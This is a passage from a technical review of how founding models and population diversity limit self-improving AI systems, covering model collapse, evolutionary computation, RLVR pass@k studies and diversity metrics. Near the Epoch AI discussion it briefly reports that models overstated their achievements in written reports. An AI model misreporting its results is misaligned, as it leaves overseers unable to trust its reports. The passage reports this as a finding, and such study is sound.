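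Later studies showed that collapse depends on discarding the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that it does not occur if each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Drift theory explains why. A variant in the original data stays in the pool, so its frequency may shrink but never reaches zero. Kazdan and colleagues found in 2025 that quality still declines, but slowly, when each generation trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

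One of these later results bears directly on the number of founders. Hodel and West split a fixed body of text among several models and trained each on its own part. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, they found that splitting the text among fewer models made collapse faster. The total amount of data was the same, so the number of models itself mattered.

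The early experiments are a poor guide to what a self-improving system will do, because few operators would train each generation only on the unfiltered output of the last. They remain useful because they show what disappears first. A system can lose skills it seldom uses while keeping its average performance for many generations.

### Reeves's minimum population size

The founding problem also arises in evolutionary computation, which breeds programs and other solutions by imitating evolution. In a *genetic algorithm*, each candidate solution is a string of symbols, and *crossover* makes a new string by taking some positions from one parent and the rest from another. Crossover therefore cannot introduce a symbol at a position where no string in the population already has it.

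In 1993, Reeves asked how many random strings a population needs before crossover alone could reach every possible string. The requirement is that each position must show every possible symbol somewhere in the population. For strings of zeros and ones, the calculation is short. At a given position, *M* random strings all have zero with probability (1/2)ᴹ and all have one with the same probability, so one of the two symbols is missing with probability (1/2)ᴹ⁻¹. For both symbols to be present at all *l* positions, the probability is

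(1 − (1/2)ᴹ⁻¹)ˡ

For strings of length 50, a population of 17 raises this probability above 99.9%, whereas a population of eight gives 68%. The required population grows only with the logarithm of the string length, so 24 strings are enough for a length of 5,000. An earlier theory by Goldberg implied that the population must grow exponentially with string length, but experiments suggested that such large populations were unnecessary.

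Applying these small numbers to AI agents can be misleading. In Reeves's setting, each symbol has a 50% chance of appearing in any founder, so no symbol is rare. If each of 50 positions had one useful value with a frequency of 5%, the population would need about 211 random founders for the same 99.9% chance of including every useful value.

Fewer founders are needed if they are chosen systematically instead of at random. In Reeves's example, strings have six positions, with five possible symbols at each. For each position, he shuffles a list that contains every symbol twice and assigns one entry to each of ten strings. This guarantees that every symbol appears at every position in at least one string, whereas ten random strings would achieve this only about 2% of the time. An operator could do the same with harnesses. With five memory designs, five planning prompts and five toolsets, five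 agents can include all fifteen options, although they cover only five of the 125 combinations. Crossover, or a proposer that combines parts of two agents, would have to build the other 120. All of them are reachable because their parts are present, but the search is not necessarily likely to find any particular one.

### One founder can be enough: Ferreira's experiments

The analysis so far assumes that nothing new enters the population after founding. *Analyzing the Founder Effect in Simulated Evolutionary Processes Using Gene Expression Programming* (Ferreira, 2002) compares evolution with and without new variation. Programs encoded as strings of 78 symbols had to find the formula 4*n*⁴ + 3*n*³ + 2*n*² + *n* from its first ten values. Each run started with between 1 and 50 random programs that scored above zero. These reproduced to fill a population of 50, which then evolved for 100 generations.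 Ferreira measured the success rate at each setting over 100 runs.

In populations that changed only by mutation, which replaced each symbol with a 5% probability, the number of founders made no difference to the success rate. With an ordinary random start, 96% of runs found the exact formula, and populations descended from a single program did about as well.

The other populations changed only by recombination, the exchange of segments between programs. Populations with one founder could not evolve, because exchanging segments between identical programs produces the same program. Those with two to five founders almost never succeeded. More founders helped, but even populations with 50 succeeded much less often than single-founder populations that used mutation.

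The last result shows that a population can meet Reeves's criterion and still fail to find the solution. If the symbols were about equally likely at the start, 50 random programs would almost certainly have included every symbol in every position where it could occur. The correct formula was therefore reachable, but the populations usually became uniform before they found it. In one run that Ferreira plots, all the programs were identical by generation 86 and stuck on a mediocre solution.

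Ferreira calls recombination a *homogenizing* operator because it drives a population towards uniformity, and calls mutation *non-homogenizing*. Mutation has a practical advantage because a system that uses it can start from a single working program, and for hard problems even one may be difficult to find at random.

The experiment used one easy problem and a high mutation rate. At 5% of 78 symbols, each new program had about four changes, so a run tried roughly 20,000 changes in all. The result does not imply that one founder would be enough if changes were scarce or the problem were harder.

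### Lenski's bacteria

The longest-running test of starting with little genetic diversity uses the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes how Richard Lenski set up 12 populations in identical flasks in February 1988. Each population grew from a single clone, so it began with an *H* of zero. Lenski used two clones, which differed only by two neutral mutations. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so all the variation that selection has acted on since then came from new mutations.

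*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (Lenski, 2017) reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter than its ancestor (measured as growth rate in direct competition) over 50,000 generations, and that improvement had slowed but not stopped. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations and found that mean fitness rose by another 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. A curve with an upper limit, fitted to the earlier data, had predicted a rise of 1.3%, while one that keeps rising ever more slowly had predicted 3.9%.

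Starting from a single founder therefore did not visibly limit fitness in this environment. The large supply of mutations explains much of this. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each culture to a fresh flask. Based on the cell densities in *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, that 1% is about five million cells, so the daily bottleneck causes little drift. Each population has tested billions of mutations. Half of them also evolved higher mutation rates, and that half gained fitness slightly faster.

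The same experiment shows that a useful trait may fail to evolve even when mutations are abundant. The growth medium contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to use it after about 31,000 generations, but none of the other eleven had done so by generation 66,000. According to Lenski, this was not due to a shortage of mutations. The bacteria needed a rare rearrangement that placed a transporter gene next to a new switch, and efficient growth also required certain other mutations to be in place.

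An observer who saw only the other eleven populations might have concluded that this ancestor's descendants could never use citrate. General improvement is therefore weak evidence that a particular design is within practical reach. The twelve populations from one founder had independent chances at a rare step, but they mostly found similar improvements. In those with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein fell in just 2% of the protein-coding genes.

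### Digital organisms in small and large populations

In Lenski's experiment, every population started with little diversity and was large afterwards. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, gave every population the same start and varied its later size. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each population began as identical copies of one 15-instruction program. LaBar and Adami ran 100 populations at each of several sizes from 10 to 10,000 for 250,000 generations, and rewarded programs that evolved any of nine logic operations.

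The smallest populations, with ten programs each, evolved the most operations, a median of four. Populations of 1,000 or 10,000 evolved a median of one, and those in between evolved a median of zero. Genomes grew most in the smallest and largest populations, to medians of 35 and 36 instructions.

Small and large populations gained useful code in different ways. Most insertions into such a short program are fatal, and nearly all the others slow it down. In a population of ten, drift can spread a harmful insertion, and later mutations can turn the extra code into something useful. Selection removes harmful insertions from a large population, but so many mutations occur there that they include the rare insertions that help immediately.

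This is not a good argument for keeping an AI population at ten. Of the 100 smallest populations, 47 died out, and the medians exclude them. We can conclude only that at least 27 of the original 100 survived with four or more operations. The advantage also disappeared when LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as frequent as insertions. In that case, only the populations of 10,000 had a median above zero.

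Even the smallest populations made many attempts. At the starting rate of 0.15 mutations per program per generation, ten programs produce about 375,000 mutations in 250,000 generations. Zhang and colleagues' self-rewriting coding agent produced only 80 new agents. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a language model's edit can achieve far more than a random change to one instruction, but 80 attempts still give rare events few chances to occur.

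### When the founders stop mattering

A small extension of the drift formula reconciles these experiments with the losses calculated earlier. In each generation, drift removes a share 1/*n* of *H*. Now suppose that each new agent is of an entirely new type with a small probability *u*. Two agents that would have matched then differ if either of them has changed, so new variation adds about 2*u*(1 − *H*) per generation. The two effects balance when

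*H* = 2*nu*/(1 + 2*nu*)

The number of founders does not appear in this formula. If 1% of new agents are of new types, a population of eight settles at an *H* of about 0.14 and a population of 800 at about 0.94, regardless of how many founders each began with. If *u* is zero, *H* settles at zero, because the system loses founding types and gains no new ones.

The value of *u* should count only changes that produce something new. A proposer that gives every agent the same edit adds no variety, and the models in Xu's experiment all began with much the same two edits. *H* can also recover without the return of the variants lost at founding, because other variants may have replaced them. The replacements may not solve the same problems.

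A small founding population need not limit later generations if the system can produce variants the founders lacked, selection lets the intermediate steps survive, and the whole sequence is likely enough to occur within the available number of attempts. Ferreira's mutating programs met all three conditions on an easy problem. Only one of Lenski's twelve populations had met them for citrate use. Populations that only copy, resample or recombine existing parts cannot produce a part that all the founders lacked.

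The condition applies to each component separately, so a system can meet it for one component but not another. In the example with six agents on base model A and two on B, the proposer can write new code for any harness, so a harness feature missing at the start may well appear later. How often this happens depends on whether the language model produces something new or mostly rearranges what it has seen. For base models, *u* is zero because editing a harness can't create a new base model, so the formulas for loss at founding and by drift apply in full.

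## Judging whether the founding model limits what later generations can find

Whether descendants solve anything that their founder could not have solved with enough attempts is a better test of the founder's limits than whether they keep improving. Lenski's single-clone bacteria and coding agents bred from one founder have both kept improving, but that does not show which designs they will never find.

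### Harris's theorem and the best reachable value

Harris models self-designing AIs as an infinite tree of programs with the founding program at the root. Each program proposes each possible successor with a fixed probability, and its *fitness* is the amount of computing people give to its descendants.

In this model, a design is reachable only if a chain of possible changes leads to it and every ancestor in that chain has positive fitness. The evaluator can therefore make a design unreachable by assigning zero fitness to an intermediate version that the design depends on. To represent several founders, Harris adds an imaginary root with one branch for each, so in this model an extra founder can raise the best reachable fitness but never lower it.

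Fitness need not rise over the generations. If each program only ever proposes one successor, the tree is a single line with no alternatives to select from, and fitness can change in any way along it, including falling steadily to zero. A branching tree can also lose its best program, because programs don't have to propose copies of themselves.

Harris proves that this cannot happen under two further assumptions. The first is that reachable fitness has an upper bound. The second, *η-locking*, is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. The population's mean fitness then converges to the best reachable value. For example, the ratio of locked copies with fitness 0.9 to those with fitness 0.8 grows by 12.5% per generation, or about tenfold in 20 generations. Meanwhile, unlocked programs keep searching,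 and locked copies preserve any improvements. An archive that never deletes its best agents serves part of the same purpose by preserving the best programs found so far.

The best reachable value is a ceiling that depends on the founder, but the theorem does not determine how high it is. In one of Harris's examples, the root has fitness 1 and every program has two possible children, one fitter and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on, so descendants of the root can come as close as they like to a fitness of 2. The root's weaker child has a fitness of 0.5, and its descendants can never exceed 1. A population founded on that child alone would therefore have half the ceiling of one founded on its sibling. But Harris chose these step sizes for illustration, and nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real system.

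The theorem also ignores how long the search takes. The model tracks expected shares of an unlimited population, so a design with a probability of one in 10³⁰ still counts as reached, and it eventually takes over if it is the best. This matters when the proposer is a language model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible next token a positive probability unless the sampling settings exclude some. In principle, it can therefore write any program that fits within the length limit. Strict reachability rules out very little code, and the practical limit is which programs the proposer is at all likely to write.

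### Mutation chains that keep returning to the same structures

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this tendency directly in *Mutation Without Variation*. They gave a language model a short program and asked for a changed version, then for a changed version of that, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, so there was no selection. The programs steered an agent around a grid, using a small language with conditions, loops, sensor checks and moves. To separate structure from detail, they also reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the conditions and loops but replaces every specific move, direction or check with a placeholder. Swapping "turn left" for "turn right" gives a new program with the same skeleton.

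The experiment used 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the mutations returned to a skeleton that had already appeared. The median chain visited about 10 skeletons in 300 steps. Under classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, chains from the same starting programs visited about 143.

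These figures give a rough estimate of *u*, the chance that a new variant is of a new type. If each skeleton counts as a type, *u* is about 3% for the median language-model chain and 48% for classical mutation. Even 3% is too high for a long run, because most chains found almost all their new structures in the first 50 to 100 steps. One chain ended up alternating between two programs.

The starting program had only a modest effect on variety, while the instruction and the model mattered a great deal. Over 30 runs of each instruction, "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced an average of 140 skeletons, and "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced 1.7. Among seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one skeleton in its most repetitive chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 225. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once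 per instruction, so the ranking of models is uncertain. In this experiment, an operator who wanted more variety would have gained more by changing the model or the instruction than by changing the starting program.

The result does not establish a limit on what evolution with language models can find. The language was tiny and probably rare in the models' training data. Gurkan and colleagues did not run the programs, so the many structures from random mutation may have been mostly useless. Most importantly, a real system uses selection. It shows the proposer scores and error messages, and may return to an old parent when a branch stops improving, either of which could get the search out of a loop. Operators can still use the experiment's method as a check that needs little compute, by running a few chains without selection and discarding any instruction that keeps producing the same structures.

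### Pass@*k* and the founder's hidden abilities

Researchers have long disputed the same question about *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a standard way to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. The improved model then answers the next batch of problems. The base model is the founder, and each later version inherits its weights with small changes. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that the founder could not, or only makes it solve the same problems more reliably.

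The comparison uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts at a problem succeeds. The formula is the same as for rare edits, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With *p* = 0.001, a model succeeds 0.1% of the time with one try and 63% with a thousand. Judged on a single try, the problem would look far beyond the model, even though the model occasionally solves it.

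Researchers average pass@*k* over a set of problems, and training can raise that average at small *k* while lowering it at large *k*. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves 60 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 1% to 54%, while its pass@1,000 has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%.

According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if a trained model outperforms its base model with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1) but not with many, training has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve in the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve. This comparison is less informative at very large *k*, because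 lucky guesses count as solutions and, in the extreme, even random typing would succeed.

### The case that training only reweights the founder's abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions of them trained with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models overtook them when given more attempts, usually tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256)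 steadily fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They saw the same pattern on programming tasks, where a guess rarely passes all the tests. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that its trained version solved.

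In the one clear exception they found, a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat the base model at every *k*. This supports their view that the limit comes from learning only from the founder's own output, since the same base model could learn more from another model's examples.

Averages can hide gains that losses cancel out, so Wu and colleagues compared results question by question. They focused mainly on ProRL, an unusually long training procedure that Liu and colleagues developed in 2025 to expand what a model can solve. Wu's team gave a 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model and its founding model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The trained model solved 48 questions that the founding model never solved, but failed on 175 that the founding model solved. Losses also outnumbered gains for every other model in their main comparison.

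Part of this imbalance was unavoidable. The founder had solved 2,563 of the questions, so the trained model could lose more questions than it could gain. Questions that a model solves only once in several thousand attempts can also move in or out of the solved group by chance. Even so, if training only shifted probability towards correct answers, the trained model should still have solved most of the questions it lost.

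Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this shift loses no solutions, so pass@*k* cannot fall at any *k*. The ideal version multiplies the odds of a correct response by a constant and gives every correct response to a question the same boost. With a factor of 1,000, a success rate of 0.1% becomes 50%. The losses must therefore come from how real training departs from this ideal. For example, real training reinforces only the correct answers that happen to appear in a small sample, and an update for one problem changes the weights that the model uses for all the others. Current training often narrows the range of solutions as a side effect, but better methods might avoid this.

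The danger is greater without a reliable checker. Some methods reward whichever answer the model gives most often, so a founder's most common mistake can become the only answer its descendants give. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows that a bonus for rare answers can keep the correct one among the samples, but proves that exploration which treats all answers alike cannot overturn a wrong majority.

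### The case that training goes beyond the founder

ProRL also provides some of the best evidence on the other side. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises Liu and colleagues' own results as showing sustained expansion on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks and plateaus on others. Wu and colleagues' measurements are similarly mixed. The table gives the share of questions that an earlier ProRL model and its founder each solved on four kinds of puzzle.

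| Puzzle | Founder, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest *k* | Founder, largest *k* | ProRL, largest *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Moving boxes (boxnet) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the box-moving puzzle, the trained model still led by about 15 points at 16,384 attempts, so sampling luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. On the 20-vertex puzzle, the founder solved 90% of the questions with 4,096 attempts but none with two. Its descendant solved 98% with two, so comparing the models only at two attempts would make the descendant's ability look new.

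A second argument, made by Yuan, Chen and colleagues in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, is that a model can acquire a new skill during reinforcement learning by combining skills it already has. In their tests, according to the blog version of the paper, the model has to predict the result of transforming a string. Knowing what each of two transformations does is a different skill from working out what happens when one follows the other.

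It is hard to prove that a skill is new when nobody knows all of a model's pretraining data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pretraining a small model on artificial symbol-rewriting rules, so its training data are fully known. After reinforcement learning with only right-or-wrong feedback on the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Retraining the model on its own correct answers, a simpler method, improved results quickly at first but then levelled off.

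*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models learned to evaluate and invert functions in a finite number system, then practised problems that chain several of these steps. If their earlier training had included some two-step chains, reinforcement learning helped them solve harder ones. If it had included none, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the models could do every step separately. The founder apparently needed at least a little experience of combining steps. The tasks and models differ from those of Yuan's team, so it is unclear what determines whether a model can learn to combine steps from scratch.

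*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. If a problem takes 20 steps and a founding model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Training on easier problems might raise its success rate to 90% per step, and it would then solve the whole problem about 12% of the time. Each step was already well within the founder's abilities, so in one sense the training has only reweighted them. But no practical number of attempts would have shown that the founder could solve the problem, so an operator who wants solutions can treat this as a new ability.

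### Replies and results from 2026

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@*k* often falls at large *k* but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. Standard training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If just one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. More training on the problem cannot improve its pass@256, but it still narrows the model's range of answers. In their experiment, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

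Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that standard training has no effective way past the boundary, because there is no correct answer to reinforce. If a method scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, eight failures give it nothing to learn from. They instead penalised every wrong attempt, which leaves more probability for answers the model has not yet tried.

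A refined version of their method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems out of 30. The gains on two other benchmarks were 0.4 points or less, and the fourth showed no change. Pass@1 also rose on every benchmark, so reliability rose without a loss of coverage. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of training problems.

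Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it seems, because the base model may already have been able to solve some of them occasionally. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Two studies looked inside models for signs of something new and got different results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model favours but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Both findings could be true, since a model could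 develop new patterns elsewhere while still representing arithmetic errors the same way. Neither study establishes whether the founding model could have produced the trained model's answers if given more attempts.

The experiments support the fairly strong claim that ordinary training on a model's own answers mostly makes existing abilities reliable and often loses some rare ones. They also suggest, less firmly, that the founding model does not set a fixed limit, because the choice of problems, the treatment of failures and the length of training all affect how far a descendant goes beyond its founder. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* likewise concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

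### Open conjectures and Epoch AI's test

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are far behind the best current systems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. This conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. The models had no existing proof to copy, so any limits from their training did not confine them to known results.

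Models did less well in a test from the same month. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

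Neither the proof nor Epoch AI's test isolates the founder's effect, so the proof is not evidence that founders impose no limit, nor is the test evidence that they do. Showing that later training took OpenAI's models beyond their base model would require giving the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. The base model might conceivably have found the proof too, with an enormous amount of computation. The developers also chose the training data and problems at every stage, so the final system's abilities do not all come from a founder improving itself.

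In Epoch AI's test, the models may have failed because they chose poor experiments, misread the results or ran out of budget. They overstated their achievements in their written reports, which suggests that faulty evaluation was at least part of the problem. A different founder might have failed in the same way. Putting several founders through the same improvement process and then giving them the same task would provide better evidence of how the founder affects the result.

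### A test for a particular system

An operator can answer a narrower version of the question by comparing a founder with its descendant on tasks that the founder fails. The tasks should be new to both models and have a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, a model that never solves the task still has a 63% chance of appearing to solve it at least once in a thousand attempts.

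The first step is to run the founder many times on each task and keep the tasks it never solves. Its success rate on these tasks may still be above zero. With *n* failures and no successes, the highest rate still plausible at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

| Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

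Next, the operator runs both the descendant and the founder on the remaining tasks, with the same number of new attempts for each. Without the founder's new attempts, the comparison is misleading. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each of which the founder solves on average once in a thousand attempts. After a thousand attempts at each, about 37 will remain unsolved. If the founder then gets another thousand attempts at each of those 37, it will solve about 23, so a descendant that also solves 23 has shown no improvement.

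The founder and its descendant should be compared task by task. If they are equally good, the founder is as likely as the descendant to be the one that solves a task the other fails. If there are ten such tasks and the descendant solves nine, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

The value of *k* should reflect how many attempts the operator could realistically run. If no one would run more than 200 attempts at a task, it makes little practical difference that the founder would have succeeded after 10,000. If a descendant uses, say, ten times as much computing per attempt as the founder, a second comparison should give the founder ten times as many attempts, so that both use the same total.

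Formatting can also distort the result. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain from short training runs to models learning to present answers in the expected form. A checker that rejects correct answers because they are badly formatted will make the founder look less able than it is. To avoid this, Wu and colleagues converted answers to a standard format before marking them.

The operator should also run both models on a sample of tasks that the founder does solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer does, since a better average score can hide these losses. If the best descendant has lost many, keeping the founder in the archive preserves those abilities.

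If the descendant solves clearly more of the failed tasks than the founder does on its second run, the founder was not the limit for those tasks at that budget. If they solve about the same number, the loop has not extended what the system can find, even if the descendant is much more reliable on easier tasks. If neither solves any, the cause may be the founder, but it may also be the proposer, the evaluator or the length of the run. The operator can then run the same loop with a different founder and everything else unchanged. If the new founder's descendants solve the tasks, the original founder was limiting the system. The run is also worth repeating with the original founder and a different proposer, because the choice of model mattered so much in Gurkan and colleagues' chains.

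## Measuring diversity in a population of models or agents

An operator who changes the founder or the proposer to widen a search needs to check whether the change worked. The operator has to choose what to compare across the models or agents, and a formula for turning the comparisons into a number. Choosing what to compare usually matters more, because a population can express almost the same ideas in varied code.

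### What to compare

Text, such as the code of two harnesses or the answers of two models, is the easiest thing to compare. But a text comparison counts renamed variables as variety and gives little weight to a one-line change that lets an agent use a new tool. Distance between weights is also an unreliable sign of how differently two models work. Gilestro found that lineages of models lost the ability to merge when they had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had merely drifted apart.

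To compare behaviour, the operator runs every agent on the same tasks and records which tasks each one solves. This most directly measures the kind of diversity the operator wants, but it takes a lot of compute and the result depends on the choice of tasks. A task that all the agents pass, or all fail, shows no difference between them, even if they approached it in quite different ways.

Comparing design principles can reveal such differences, but someone has to define the principles and sort the candidates by them. Measuring ancestry requires no such judgement, since the system only has to log each agent's parents. However, closely related agents may have little in common after a large edit, and distantly related ones may have arrived at the same design.

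### Surface variety and design principles

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, measured both code and design principles in the same searches. One task was to write fast *GPU kernels*, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. For the attention step of a language model, one design principle is to split the stored data into blocks, process them in parallel and merge the partial results. Another is to pad all the data into one large matrix multiplication. Two kernels that use the same principle with different block sizes are different candidates based on the same idea.

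Ran and colleagues used four language models to search for each of four kernels, with five runs per model and kernel and a budget of 200 candidates per run. A language model then labelled the approach, or *route*, that each kernel actually executed, using a list of six to nine routes for each problem.

Among the ten fastest kernels at the end of a run, the effective number of routes averaged between 1.03 and 1.14, depending on the model. A single route accounted for 96 to 99% of these kernels. Ran's team measured code diversity as the share of five-token sequences in a pair of programs that appeared in only one of them. This share averaged 0.55 to 0.72 for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5, and 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 5. For three of the four models, an operator who monitored only the code would have mistaken the refinement of one idea for a diverse search.

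The same happened when the models designed drug-like molecules. Here the category was the *scaffold*, a molecule's core ring structure. Among the best 50 molecules, the effective number of scaffolds fell from about 40 early in the search to between 1.2 and 2.6 at the end. The average dissimilarity between the molecules' chemical fingerprints fell less, from about 0.85 to between 0.46 and 0.59. Ran and colleagues also tested GPT-4o for comparison. 83% of its proposals were new, against 33% for GPT-5.4, but the effective number of scaffolds among its best 50 molecules was only 1.06.

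Scaffolds can also be too fine a category. PiEvo, a system that revises a written list of principles as it searches, ended with an average of 30.7 effective scaffolds. But in one run, 90% of the last 1,000 attempts followed the single strategy of building molecules around a large ring.

These figures mostly describe the best candidates found so far. Selection narrows that group even if the proposer keeps trying other ideas, so the latest proposals are worth measuring separately. If the proposals are varied but the survivors are not, the operator should check the selection rule before replacing the proposer. Narrowing is not always a fault, and Ran and colleagues count it as harmful only when a run has also stalled well short of a known better solution.

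### Hill numbers

Once every candidate has a category, the operator can choose from a family of effective numbers that ecologists call *Hill numbers*. If type *i* has share *pᵢ*, the Hill number of order *q* is

(Σ*pᵢ*^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

At *q* = 0, this is the number of types. At *q* = 2, it is 1/Σ*pᵢ*², the effective number used so far. The formula is undefined at *q* = 1, but as *q* approaches 1 it approaches exp(−Σ*pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*), the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which Ran and colleagues used for routes and scaffolds. Raising *q* gives rare types less weight.

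Suppose a population has 50 candidates, 49 of one type and one of another. The number of types is 2. The entropy is −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) = 0.098, and its exponential is 1.10. The sum of squares is 0.9604 + 0.0004 = 0.9608, so 1/Σ*p*² is 1.04. With an even split, the number of types, the exponential of the entropy and 1/Σ*p*² would all be 2.

| How 50 candidates divide | Count | Entropy-based number | 1/Σ*p*² |
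|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 1 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 40, 10 | 2 | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| 25, 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 13, 13, 12, 12 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 31 of one type, 19 types with one each | 20 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

In the last two rows, the choice of order changes which population looks more diverse. The population with 19 single candidates has the higher count and entropy-based number, but the lower 1/Σ*p*². The count is more useful to an operator who wants to preserve rare ideas, while 1/Σ*p*² better describes what a typical parent will be, and reporting both requires no extra data.

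Hill numbers are easier to interpret than *H* when there are many types. Going from 10 equally common types to 20 doubles every Hill number but raises *H* only from 0.90 to 0.95.

### The Vendi score

Hill numbers treat any two types as completely different, so two harnesses that differ in one prompt count as much as two with nothing in common. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an effective number that uses degrees of similarity instead. The operator gives each pair of items a similarity from 0 to 1 and arranges the values in an *n* × *n* matrix, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing the matrix by *n* gives one whose *eigenvalues* sum to 1. They measure how much of the total lies along each independent direction of variation. The Vendi score treats them as shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

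exp(−Σ*λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*)

It equals *n* if the *n* items are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are identical. The similarity function must never produce negative eigenvalues.

Suppose four agents cover every combination of base models A and B with harnesses 1 and 2. The similarity between two agents is 1 if they share both components, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. The similarity matrix divided by the number of agents has eigenvalues 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the Vendi score is 2.83. If each agent is counted as a distinct type, the Hill number is 4 at every order. A population with two agents that combine A with harness 1 and two that combine B with harness 2 has a Vendi score of 2 and a Hill number of 2 at every order.

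| Population | Hill number, any order | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.83 |
| A1, A1, B2, B2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Average dissimilarity, taken here over all pairs including each agent with itself, is the same for both populations, even though the second always pairs a given harness with the same base model. Friedman and Dieng give this insensitivity to correlated features as one reason to prefer the Vendi score.

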